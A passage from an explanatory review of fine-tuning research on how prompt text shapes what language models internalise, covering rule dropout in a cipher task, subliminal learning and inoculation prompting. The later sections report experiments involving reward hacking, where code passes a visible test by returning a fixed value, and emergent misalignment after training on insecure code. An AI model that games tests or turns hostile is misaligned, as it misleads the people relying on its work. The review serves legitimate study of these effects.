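The researchers withheld the passages on five of the question sets to measure how well the models could answer from memory. The models trained with passages lost their advantage and did about as well as the others or worse. Their training had made them better at using a supplied passage, but it had not improved their recall and may have weakened it.

*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* attributes this to gradual forgetting, because a model has no need to retrieve an answer from its weights if the passage always supplies it. But the models trained with passages averaged 68.4 on eight general benchmarks, compared with 68.2 for the others. Some of these benchmarks include science questions, so the training can't have erased factual knowledge on a large scale. The models may have kept most of their knowledge but used it less when answering the kind of questions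 they had trained on. An analysis of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, is consistent with this explanation. Models trained with passages attended more to the passage, while the others attended more to their own earlier output.

The researchers also trained a version in which the loss counted the passage as well as the response. This version answered better from memory when given no passage, but made less use of passages when it had them. In *New News*, the loss also counted the news, but the models still couldn't apply it. The passages here, however, mostly agreed with what the models had learned in pre-training. Predicting them may be enough to keep that knowledge available, while an invented operation requires the model to learn something new and apply it.

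### Relevant documents and longer contexts

A model could do badly without its usual documents simply because its prompts had become much shorter. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, avoided this problem by varying the relevance of the training documents while keeping their number the same. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Eight documents preceded every training question, of which none, four or all eight came from the question's field and the rest from other fields. They computed the loss only on the answer.

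Training with more relevant documents made the models better at new questions when the test prompt contained documents supporting the right answer. It also made them less accurate when the prompt contained no documents, and easier to mislead with documents that supported a wrong answer. All the models had trained with eight documents in the prompt, so the change in prompt length can't explain why some were more accurate than others without documents.

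But the test questions were new, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the models stored particular facts from the training documents. The models trained with relevant documents may have learned less from the training questions, or they may have made less use of what they already knew.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also examined which parts of the network the training changed. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and earlier research links them to stored facts. Compared with fine-tuning on questions alone, training with eight relevant documents shifted the gradients away from the feed-forward layers and towards the attention layers. The shift was statistically significant in 19 of 20 combinations of model and field.

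To test whether this mattered, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained three of the smaller models with relevant documents, updating either only the feed-forward layers or only the attention layers. Updating only the feed-forward layers made models better at answering without documents, while updating only the attention layers made them better at using supporting documents and easier to mislead. This is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than the gradients alone, because the researchers changed the mechanism directly.

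They also prove a result about the least a model needs to store. Write *τ* for the unknown facts or rule behind the data, *W* for the weights and *I*(*W*; *τ*) for the information that the weights contain about *τ*. Let

$$\mathcal{I}_k(\rho) = \inf I(W;\tau) \quad \text{such that the expected loss is at most } \rho$$

for a model that sees a context of size *k*. If a larger context of size *m* contains everything in the smaller one, then

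$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \leq \mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$$

The proof is short: a model with the larger context can ignore the extra text and do whatever the other model does.

Suppose each of the depot's four colours goes to a different bay. There are 24 possible assignments, so if all are equally likely, the weights need at least log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information about the assignment to sort every parcel correctly without the list. With the list in the prompt, the minimum is zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach this minimum, and a model could sort parcels from the list and still store all 4.6 bits.

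Training models with more solved examples in the prompt didn't always make them depend on those examples. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained very small transformers from scratch on four artificial tasks, varying the number of solved examples in the prompt. They then compared the models' performance when the examples were correct and when they followed a wrong rule. Adding examples made the models more dependent on them in the tasks with bits and strings of letters. It made almost no difference in the two tasks with digits, one of them a simple cipher that shifts every digit by the same amount. The average gradient fell only in the tasks where dependence grew, which suggests that the examples offered an easier solution there.

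### Longer windows in pre-training

*Information Abundance Paradox* also reports that long contexts in pre-training can weaken performance. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on long books from Project Gutenberg. They kept the training text at 10 billion tokens but varied the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, from 512 to about 32,000 tokens. Scores on language-understanding tests and on questions without supporting documents rose until the window reached about 2,000 tokens, then fell. The models predicted ordinary text best with a window of about 8,000 tokens.

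This is weaker evidence about storage than the fine-tuning experiment, because the best window also depended on the length of the test texts:

| Test data | Average length in tokens | Best training window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 28 | 512 |
| LAMBADA | 88 | 2,048 |
| WikiSPAN | 504 | 8,192 |

Models with long windows may therefore have done worse partly because the test texts were much shorter than the training texts. Even the largest model was tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show which window length would work best for a modern one.

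Uzunoglu and colleagues also compared released versions of the Phi-3 and OLMo 3 models. The long-context versions did significantly worse in 20 of the 23 comparisons, but they had gone through additional training, so the longer context window may not have been the cause.

### A stated rule can also displace learning from examples

In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text, which often fail to work out a rule from example images. The researchers built 23,578 training items, each with one to five example images and their answers, followed by a new image. The rule might be to count objects or to do arithmetic with the numbers at the corners of a triangle. All items had the same general instruction, so the model had to infer the rule from the examples.

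For comparison, they trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the same items with the rule stated in the prompt. They tested both versions and the original model on five other tasks without stating the rule. They also shuffled the answers among the example images to see how much the models relied on correct examples:

| Training | Accuracy with two examples | Accuracy with four examples | Drop after shuffling the answers to four examples |
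|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 66.6% | 30.9 points |
| Rule stated | 69.6% | 78.9% | 42.8 points |
| Rule hidden | 74.5% | 88.6% | 52.3 points |

Stating the rule cut the gain from 17.0 to 12.1 points with two examples and from 22.0 to 12.3 with four. The model trained with stated rules also lost less when the answers were in the wrong order, so it had learned to rely less on the examples. Training with the rule stated still produced more than half of the gain, which supports a weaker claim than Shabtay and colleagues' conclusion that hiding the rule is necessary.

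These scores measure how well the models use examples, not whether they have stored a rule. The rules varied between training items, and the test prompts contained the examples needed to infer each new rule. When Shabtay and colleagues removed the examples, training with hidden rules did not help. The model trained that way scored about 26%, compared with about 32% for the original model.

The result still resembles contextual shadowing. In both cases, a model that could get the answer from explicit text learned less about how to get it from another source, which was its weights in *New News* and the images here.

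Shabtay and colleagues also hid the answers to a random half of the example images during training, a method related to rule dropout. Average accuracy over 11 tasks was 77.4%, the same as with all the answers visible, but the model's attention to the images was more consistent.

### Prompts that help because they leave the answer out

Extra text in the training prompt doesn't always reduce learning. Choi, Asif and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 2 chat models on medical texts and financial news. Before each text they placed one of ten study prompts, which told the model, for example, to concentrate on the core principles or to look for hidden assumptions. The loss counted only the text after the prompt. They compared this with training on the same texts without study prompts:

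| Model and field | Average score before training | Trained without study prompts | Trained with study prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, medicine | 45.05 | 45.96 | 47.81 |
| 13B, medicine | 53.61 | 54.31 | 56.56 |
| 7B, finance | 61.48 | 63.64 | 67.96 |
| 13B, finance | 63.92 | 67.45 | 70.45 |

Both models did modestly better with study prompts on all seven medical tests. In finance, they improved mainly on two of the three tests, and their scores on the third hardly changed.

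This doesn't contradict contextual shadowing, because a study prompt doesn't reveal the content of the text that follows. A model that reads "concentrate on the core principles" still has to predict every medical fact in the next article, so it still makes errors it can learn from. The equivalent at the depot would be to replace the list of bays with "Pay close attention to where each colour goes". The model would still have to use the answers to learn that green parcels go to bay 7.

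That explains why study prompts needn't block learning, but not why they improve it. Choi and colleagues argue that the meaning of the prompt steers the gradients in a useful direction. To test this, they used prompts suggesting that the financial texts were wrong. Average scores were 3.41 points lower than with the normal study prompts for the smaller model and 2.39 lower for the larger one, but still 0.91 and 0.61 points higher than with no prompt. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the advice in the prompts.

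Choi and colleagues also tested their explanation on a small transformer that had learned simple linear functions. They trained it on more complex functions built from these, sometimes with the values of the simpler function in the prompt. The correct values helped it learn, but random numbers in their place did not. However, these values give direct information about the task, unlike a general instruction to think critically. The experiment shows that useful intermediate results can speed up learning, but it falls short of explaining the effect of study prompts.

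Prompts tailored to each batch of texts helped less than fixed, general ones. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the tailored prompts, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.31 on the medical tests with these, 47.81 with the fixed prompts and 45.96 with none. One tailored prompt named the virus and the laboratory technique in the study that followed, so it revealed part of what the model had to predict. The smaller gain could be a mild form of contextual shadowing, but the tailored prompts also differed in wording and in the advice they gave, and a gap of 1.5 points is too small to show which of these mattered.

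## An experiment with cipher rules shown always, sometimes or never

Park and colleagues trained models on prompts that either always contained the news or never did. In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) also tried the cases in between, by leaving some of the rules out of each training prompt (rule dropout). Their rules came from an invented cipher, so the model couldn't have learned them in pre-training.

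### A cipher made of phrasebooks

The cipher changes a string of letters in several steps. Each step moves every letter one place to the left, with the first letter going to the end, then splits the string into pairs and replaces each pair using its own phrasebook. A phrasebook lists a replacement for every possible pair of letters. No two pairs share a replacement, so anyone with the phrasebooks can run the cipher backwards.

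The conference slides of Zhu and colleagues give an example with two steps:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Start | AB CD EF GH |
| Shift | BC DE FG HA |
| Replace, using BC → eb, DE → hd, FG → af, HA → gc | eb hd af gc |
| Shift | bh da fg ce |
| Replace, using bh → γβ, da → απ, fg → θδ, ce → ζμ | γβ απ θδ ζμ |

The shift makes the cipher hard to learn from examples because it puts the two letters of a pair into different pairs at the next step. The final μ comes from "ce", but the c comes from HA and the e from BC, so μ depends on four letters of the original string. Every further step adds two more. Without the shift, each pair would just turn into another pair at every step, and all the phrasebooks would combine into one.

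The experiments used five steps and alphabets of 8 or 10 letters. With 10 letters, each phrasebook has 100 rules, and each letter of the answer depends on a stretch of ten input letters, which has 10 billion possible combinations. A million training strings of about 30 letters contain only about 15 million such stretches, so a model can't succeed by memorising them and has to learn the phrasebooks or something equivalent. Writing down all the phrasebooks takes about 2,600 bits, compared with 4.6 bits for the parcel depot's list.

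### Teaching the model to read phrasebooks

Zhu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model that had not been trained on the task. They first trained it to apply whatever phrasebooks its prompt contained, using 300,000 random sets of phrasebooks with the smaller alphabet and a million with the larger one. Each set came with a single string, so memorising a set would not have helped with any other item.

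At first, the training answers included the string after each step. These intermediate strings would have revealed parts of the phrasebooks, which Zhu and colleagues wanted to keep out of the model's output. They gradually replaced the strings with meaningless filler tokens, until the model produced only fillers followed by the final string. The fillers gave the model extra computation before it answered.

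The resulting model could apply any cipher rules it was shown but had stored none. In terms of the gradient argument, it began the main experiment already able to answer almost without error whenever the rules were in the prompt.

### Five schedules

For the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues used one fixed set of phrasebooks. They trained copies of the model on 10,000 to a million strings, using each string once and computing no loss on the rule text. The schedules differed in which rules the training prompts contained. The test prompts contained new strings and no rules, and the score was the share of answer letters the model predicted correctly. Guessing would give 12.5% with 8 letters and 10% with 10.

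| Schedule | Rules in the training prompt | Result without rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Needs about ten times as much data as dropout |
| Always shown | Every rule that the string requires | About chance |
| Fixed dropout | The required rules, minus a random 20% | Nearly perfect |
| Annealed dropout | The required rules plus 25% unneeded ones; the share dropped rises from 0 to 100% over the first 60% of training, then stays at 100% | Nearly perfect, with the least data |
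| Wrong rules | As in annealed dropout, but with incorrect rules | About chance |

With 8 letters, both kinds of dropout gave nearly perfect accuracy after training on 50,000 strings. With 10 letters, annealed dropout reached that accuracy after 100,000 strings and fixed dropout after 250,000.

It is less clear how much the rules reduce the amount of training data needed. The paper gives a factor of 10, but a lay summary by Zhu and colleagues gives 20. The two numbers may come from comparing the largest dataset with those of 100,000 and 50,000 strings, which are 10 and 20 times smaller. The paper also describes the task as too difficult for this model to learn without rules, in which case the true factor could be larger than either.

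Zhu and colleagues give no exact score for the always-shown schedule. In their plot, several of the control runs overlap at about the level of random guessing, and they conclude that training requires dropout. This matches contextual shadowing and the prediction from the gradient argument.

But the always-shown model was never trained on prompts with missing rules, so it may have stored something that it couldn't use without the full set. The models trained with fixed dropout make this less likely. A string of 28 letters needs up to 70 rules, 14 at each step, and their training prompts lacked at most about 14 of these on average. These models were practically never trained on a prompt without any rules, yet their answers to such prompts were nearly perfect. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because their training, unlike the always-shown model's, included prompts with some rules missing.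 Brief retraining on prompts without rules would help to settle the question.

The wrong-rules schedule failed even though it had the same answers as annealed dropout and a similar amount of text in the prompt, which shows that the benefit comes from the content of the rules. Annealed dropout also didn't help when Zhu and colleagues skipped the first stage and started from a model that couldn't yet use phrasebooks.

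In the paper's sample prompts, the task name and the headings of the five phrasebooks remain even when all the rules are removed. A model that succeeds on these prompts must be drawing the rules from its weights, but it may be able to do so only when the headings are present.

### Rules that appeared in the prompt but were never needed

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a model stores a rule just because it keeps appearing in the prompt. They split a phrasebook's rules into two groups. Rules from both groups appeared in the prompts, but the training strings required only the rules in one group. They trained with annealed dropout and 10 letters, and repeated the experiment for each of the five phrasebooks.

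The models could translate new strings that required rules from the first group. They did no better than chance on strings that required rules from the other group, whichever phrasebook the researchers had divided. Leaving out an unneeded rule doesn't make any training answer harder to predict, so storing that rule would not reduce the model's error. The always-shown schedule fails for a related reason, since the model needs every rule but is always shown the ones it needs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model internalises only those rules whose absence raises the training loss.

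If a developer fine-tunes a model on customer-service cases and drops random clauses of a long policy, the model will probably not learn a clause about lost passports unless some of the cases involve a lost passport.

### Locating each phrasebook by swapping layers

The network's score without the rules in the prompt shows that its weights contain them, but not where. To find out, Zhu and colleagues first studied how the original reader used the text. They changed ten of the required rules in one phrasebook and measured how much this altered the network's internal activity after each of its 28 layers. Changes to later phrasebooks first showed up in later layers, so the network apparently carried out the steps of the cipher in order, from lower to higher layers. Changing rules that the string didn't require had almost no effect, so the position of the text in the prompt can't explain the pattern.

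They then replaced a run of consecutive layers in the reader with the same layers from a model that had learned the 8-letter phrasebooks from 100,000 strings. They tried every possible run. The prompt contained only four of the five phrasebooks, so if the combined model still translated correctly, the transplanted layers must have supplied the missing one.

A few layers were enough for each phrasebook, and these groups of layers didn't overlap between phrasebooks. Each group ended at about the layer where the original reader began to process the same phrasebook from the prompt. The trained model therefore seems to supply each rule from its weights by about the layer where the network used to take it from the prompt. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found something similar in much smaller networks, where copying from the prompt and using stored labels shared a layer.

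The locations were similar under fixed and annealed dropout, so they probably depended more on how the model had learned to read than on the dropout schedule. The models also needed fewer strings to learn the later phrasebooks than the earlier ones, probably because an error in the last step appears directly in the answer, while an error in the first step must pass through four more phrasebooks.

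### A model that applies the rules but cannot recite them

Zhu and colleagues next tried to extract the rules from the trained models as text. They gave a model part of the phrasebook text, followed by the left side of a rule, such as "a b ->", and checked whether it continued with the correct pair. They also tried blocking the filler tokens, and then everything except letters from the correct alphabet. The table shows how often the most probable continuation was correct for a model trained with annealed dropout on 100,000 strings with 10 letters. Random guessing within the correct alphabet would succeed 1% of the time.

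| Permitted output | Phrasebooks 1 to 4 | Phrasebook 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0.00% | 0.20% |
| Anything except fillers | 0.00% | 0.20% |
| Only letters of the correct alphabet | 1.66% | 0.20% |

Other models did slightly better than chance when restricted to the correct alphabet. The highest rate was 3.18%, for a model with 8 letters, compared with 1.56% for guessing. Zhu and colleagues therefore accept that a trace of the text is detectable, but it is far too weak to reconstruct a phrasebook.

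This is a more extreme version of Agarwal's result with recipes, in which a model avoided certain ingredients but couldn't list them. The cause is probably that the training loss excluded the rule text. The models had applied "HA → gc" thousands of times in training but were never trained to write it.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the result may matter for privacy and copyright, because a developer could train a model using a text that nobody could later extract from it. However, they tried only a few simple extraction methods, and it can be possible to infer a rule from a model's answers even if the model never outputs the rule itself. Someone who knows four of the phrasebooks can work out the fifth from the model's ordinary answers by running the cipher forwards from the input and backwards from the output to the unknown step.

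### A simplified model with separate text and weights

Nobody can yet analyse mathematically how a 28-layer transformer learns this task. Zhu and colleagues instead studied a surrogate, a much simpler model that performs the steps of the cipher in order, as Llama appeared to do. At step *i*, it uses two tables of numbers. The matrix *C*ᵢ contains the rules in the prompt, and the matrix *W*ᵢ contains what training has stored. If *V*ᵢ represents the string before the step, the surrogate computes

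$$V_{i+1} = \mathrm{HardMax}(C_i + W_i)\,\mathrm{Shift}(V_i)$$

Each column of the matrices corresponds to one pair of letters, and each row to one possible replacement. HardMax changes the largest number in each column to 1 and the others to 0, so the surrogate always picks the replacement with the highest total.

For an alphabet with only two letters, x and y, a column has four entries. Suppose that the correct replacement for some pair is yx, but the weights slightly favour xy:

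| | xx | xy | yx | yy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (*C*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Weights (*W*) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | |
| Total with the rule in the prompt | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | yx |
| Total without the rule | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | xy |

When the prompt contains the rule, the surrogate answers correctly despite its wrong weights, as long as every stored number is smaller than ½ in absolute value. Training then has no error with which to correct the weights. Once the rule is removed, the answers show the error and training can correct it. The surrogate thus reproduces an extreme form of contextual shadowing, in which the rule text completely hides the state of the weights.

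### How much data each method needs

Zhu and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed to learn the cipher without any rules grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof covers methods that learn from averages over many examples, including standard gradient descent. These methods make progress when one candidate solution fits the answers slightly better than another, but in this task almost every wrong candidate fits equally badly.

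The case of two letters shows why. There are 24 possible phrasebooks, and in each one the first letter of the replacement depends on the original pair in one of three ways. It can follow the first letter, follow the second, or indicate whether the two differ. (It may also be flipped, which makes no difference to the argument.) Two random phrasebooks agree on this with a probability of ⅓, and otherwise their first letters are uncorrelated. For two random ciphers with *d* steps, the probability of any correlation in the first letter of the answer is at most

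$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{7}{9}\right)^{d-1}$$

This is 12% for five steps and 3.5% for ten. There is therefore an exponentially large collection of ciphers in which no two are correlated, so a learner looking for the right one gets no hint from trying the others. For alphabets of *n* letters, the collection has at least $n^{\Omega(d)}$ members, where the exponent grows in proportion to *d*.

With rules in the prompt, a simple search is enough. It hides a single rule, tries each of the *n*² possible replacements in the weights until the answer is right, stores that replacement and moves on to the next rule. There are *n*² rules in each of the *d* phrasebooks, so the search runs the surrogate at most *n*⁴*d* times. With 10 letters this is 50,000 runs for five steps and 100,000 for ten. Zhu and colleagues measure the amount of data by the total length of all the strings used, including repeats,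 and prove that it grows no faster than

$$n^6\, d \log d$$

The two bounds are not fully comparable, because one is for gradient-based learning and the other for a search designed for this task. For gradient descent with rule dropout, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound proportional to *n*⁴, but only for ciphers with two steps. They conjecture that the method also works for more steps. In support of this, a surrogate with 10 steps and 10 letters quickly learned all its phrasebooks by gradient descent. A transformer that they built by hand to carry out the surrogate's calculation also learned them quickly, but they had to use the Adam optimiser because ordinary gradient descent often got stuck.

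### Why the remaining rules make an error informative

At the depot, a large error was enough for the weights to learn quickly. In the cipher task, prompts without rules also produce large errors, but those errors don't identify which rule to change.

In the two-step example, suppose the only missing rule is HA → gc, and the model gets the last four letters, θδζμ, wrong. The prompt still contains fg → θδ and ce → ζμ, so the correct answer implies that the missing letters were g and c. If both phrasebooks are missing, a vast number of intermediate strings could lead to the same answer, and the model cannot determine which of its rules caused the error.

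Zhu and colleagues measured this effect in the surrogate using the first phrasebook, whose rules are furthest from the answer. Their measure, gradient prediction accuracy, is how often the replacement that the gradient would strengthen most for a missing rule is the correct one. The accuracy always fell when they left out more rules, and it fell further when the missing rules came from several phrasebooks. Averaging the gradient over more strings helped, but couldn't fully compensate for leaving out many rules.

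This is why dropout can be better than showing all the rules or none of them. Leaving out a few produces errors that can be traced to particular rules. Zhu and colleagues sometimes narrowed the omissions further by removing rules from only one randomly chosen phrasebook at a time.

Under annealed dropout, the model can use rules it has already stored in place of the missing text, so its later errors may stay informative even as more text is removed from the prompt.

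### Learning with privileged information

Zhu and colleagues present their method as a version of learning using privileged information, an idea that the statistician Vladimir Vapnik developed in the 2000s. Vapnik added a teacher's explanation to the usual input and label of each training example. The learner has this explanation during training but not at test time. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) later treated this idea and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, as cases of a single framework.

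The explanation doesn't have to be technical. According to *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (2013), Vapnik found that poetic descriptions of images of digits helped a learner more than higher-resolution versions of the images. Vapnik's algorithm, SVM+, could ignore the extra information where it didn't help. A language model that reads the extra information in its prompt has no such safeguard and can come to depend on text it won't have later. *When Context Returns* (2026) applies the term "privileged context" to system prompts and other helpful text that a model is meant to internalise.

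In a larger-scale example from pre-training, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of its text, then finished training on text without addresses. With 33% less data, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average performance of ordinary pre-training. An address reveals little of the document's content, so the model still has to learn most of the text.

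*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars and found that training with metadata labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. Models trained with the labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a small part of it.

### Why the rules helped here

The cipher result is compatible with contextual shadowing, because the rules helped only when some of them were missing. It also mattered that the model could already read the rules and that the answers alone were a poor guide to them. The depot meets only the first of these two conditions. An item without the list directly gives the bay for one colour, so dropout should have little advantage there over always leaving the list out.

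The *AutoMaster* result is harder to reconcile with the claim that dropout is necessary, because Chen and colleagues got better results by keeping their written advice in every training prompt. The difference may lie in the training answers. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) examined successful demonstrations that a teacher model had produced with written advice in its prompt. Depending on the task and model, 18.3% to 75.4% of them contained references that made no sense without the advice.

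Telling the teacher not to mention the advice made this worse. On 1,000 simulated household tasks, the share rose from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because some outputs referred to that instruction. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by using fillers, which can't refer to anything. *SKILL0* (2026) gradually withdraws such advice from agents during reinforcement learning.

It is uncertain how far the cipher result extends to ordinary fine-tuning. The result comes from one artificial task and one model with 3 billion parameters, and the proofs concern a surrogate. A company policy has exceptions and vague terms, and its clauses don't divide neatly into steps that a network could store in separate layers.

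The savings in data also don't count the data used to teach the model to read a phrasebook. That stage used 300,000 strings for the smaller alphabet, six times the 50,000 that annealed dropout then needed. The comparison between schedules is still fair because they all started from the same trained model. A developer could also reuse that model for other phrasebooks. Current models can already follow many written policies without this training, but if a model can't yet apply a rule from its prompt, dropout alone would probably not be enough.

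## Behaviour that depends on a fixed training prompt

Zhu and colleagues' models may have come to depend on the phrasebook headings, which contain no rules but appeared in every training prompt. Similarly, a depot model trained without the list could still depend on a fixed opening line about Harrow depot.

Both would be cases of conditionalization, in which a trained behaviour appears mainly when a pattern from the training prompts is present. According to *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, even the special markers around a system prompt can be such a pattern.

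### A preference that appears under one name

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example, because its training prompt has nothing to do with the behaviour. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model that has been told to love wolves, for example, writes lists of three-digit numbers. Researchers discard anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a "student" model on the lists. Afterwards, the student sometimes names the wolf as its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned animals.

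Nief and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under different system prompts. One was the model's default, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Another named ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, and a third was empty. The table shows how often the students' answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training:

| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
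|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Changing the system prompt removed nearly the whole effect. The small preference that the student trained under the Qwen prompt shows under the other two prompts is probably just the usual rate for those prompts, since students trained under different prompts score almost the same there.

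The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so they could switch the added weights on or off at individual tokens. Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when the added weights were on only at the word "Qwen", but it disappeared when they were on everywhere except at that word.

Not every fixed text had this effect. The rate for wolves was 74.4% with a prompt that named Claude, but only 10.8% with a paragraph of gibberish, even though training and test prompts matched. The preference also did not transfer when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. The effect is therefore fragile. It shows that a model can tie a behaviour to one irrelevant word, but not that models usually do.

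### Requesting a trait so that the model learns less of it

In October 2025, two groups published papers on inoculation prompting, which deliberately uses this dependence. The developer requests an unwanted behaviour during training and removes the request at test time, hoping that the model will link the behaviour to the request and learn everything else in the data more generally.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these answers under three system prompts, then tested it on other questions with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise."

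| System prompt in training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| You are a helpful assistant. | 2% | 0% |
| You always respond in Spanish. | 75% | 0% |
| You always speak in all-caps. | 0% | 96% |

None of the training answers were in capitalised English or ordinary Spanish, so the training prompt alone determined whether the capitals or the Spanish carried over. The result also depended on the test prompt, falling from 75% to 35% without "Be concise". In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also reduced the use of capitals, which the researchers had wanted to keep.

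They then applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Training with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced these answers, and the model still wrote insecure code. A prompt that described subtle errors in the code also worked, but a placebo prompt with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not.

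Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter base model entirely on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. Their training prompts asked for this cheating, for example by requesting code that would pass the visible test and fail on anything else. With two of the four requests they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Models trained with four unrelated instructions, including one not to write C#, did much worse.

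Another of their experiments inoculated a model against an ordinary shortcut. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this. Stating the false pattern in the training prompt prevented most of the accuracy loss that the pattern would otherwise have caused. Stating a similar pattern about food or shoe size helped much less.

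Both groups give much the same explanation as the gradient argument, that a prompt which already brings out the unwanted trait leaves the model less of it to learn. In support, Wichers and colleagues found that requests which brought out more of the trait before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. In the base model, however, the requests worked even though none of them made it cheat before training. It may have learned early in training to connect the request with cheating, which is how *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* suggests the method generally works.

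### Two ways for a trait to go missing

Wichers and colleagues propose a rough formula that helps to separate inoculation from conditionalization. Score a trait from 0 to 100. Let *T*₀ be the untrained model's score under the test prompt, *T*ₚ its score under the training prompt, and *T*_d the level in the training data. If training brings the model to *T*_d under the training prompt, its score under the test prompt becomes

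$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T_d - T_p)$$

The factor *k* is the share of the change that carries over from one prompt to the other. Inoculation makes the term in brackets small for the unwanted trait, while conditionalization makes *k* small, which affects every trait.

Suppose the training answers are playful and in French, with 90 points for each trait, and only the French is wanted. The untrained model scores 10 for playfulness, or 80 if the prompt asks for it, and 0 for French either way. The formula gives these scores under a neutral test prompt:

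| Training prompt | *k* | Playfulness | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for playful answers | 1 | 20 | 90 |
| Asks for playful answers | 0.2 | 12 | 18 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.2 | 26 | 18 |

Only the first prompt inoculated the model selectively. The French scores are needed to see this, because three of the prompts seem to inoculate the model when only playfulness is measured.

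A model can also fail to learn a wanted trait when *k* is 1. In one experiment, a request for playful answers stopped GPT-4.1 mini from learning empathy, because the request had already made its answers more empathetic. If a prompt brings out everything in the training data, the term in brackets is zero for every trait and the model learns nothing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* treats this as a flaw in some inoculation experiments, because the prompt stops all learning instead of selecting what the model learns. The depot's list is such a prompt, since it lets the model produce every training answer.

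Wichers and colleagues estimated *k* for 32 combinations of data, prompt and trait in GPT-4.1 mini. It was close to 1 throughout, though somewhat lower for large changes, so there was little conditionalization in that experiment.

### Irrelevant prompts and rephrasings in seven setups

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) reports much stronger conditionalization in a similar experiment with a Qwen2.5 model. The researchers repeated seven setups from the two inoculation papers and added two kinds of training prompt. Irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", test the effect of a fixed text that doesn't request the trait. Rephrased prompts make the same request in up to thousands of different wordings, so the model has no fixed text to rely on.

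The evidence grades in the table are the study's own. In the medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking setups, the "wanted" trait is the narrow behaviour the model learns from the data, and the unwanted trait is emergent misalignment.

| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppressed traits | Fixed inoculation prompts also suppressed the wanted trait | Rephrasing restored some of the wanted trait |
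|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Programming problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

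When models were fine-tuned on answers that were both French and playful, a fixed training prompt asking for playfulness suppressed both traits. Replacing it with thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French but only slightly increased playfulness. This was the best result, but in most other setups rephrasing also restored much of the unwanted trait, and with insecure code it eliminated the benefit of inoculation.

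When the two traits were writing in Spanish and writing in capitals, irrelevant prompts made both carry over better to new kinds of question. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. On mathematics problems like those in training, the irrelevant prompts made no difference, because the model showed both traits almost all the time even without them.

Two setups were hard to reproduce. The programming problems produced no statistically significant emergent misalignment. In the setup with toxic replies, the untrained model scored about 0.32 for persuasiveness, compared with about 0.08 in the original experiment, so training made the replies less persuasive instead of more. When the researchers added citing sources as a wanted trait to the medical and toxic data, fixed inoculation prompts no longer suppressed it. They suspect that misalignment itself had made the model cite fewer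 sources.

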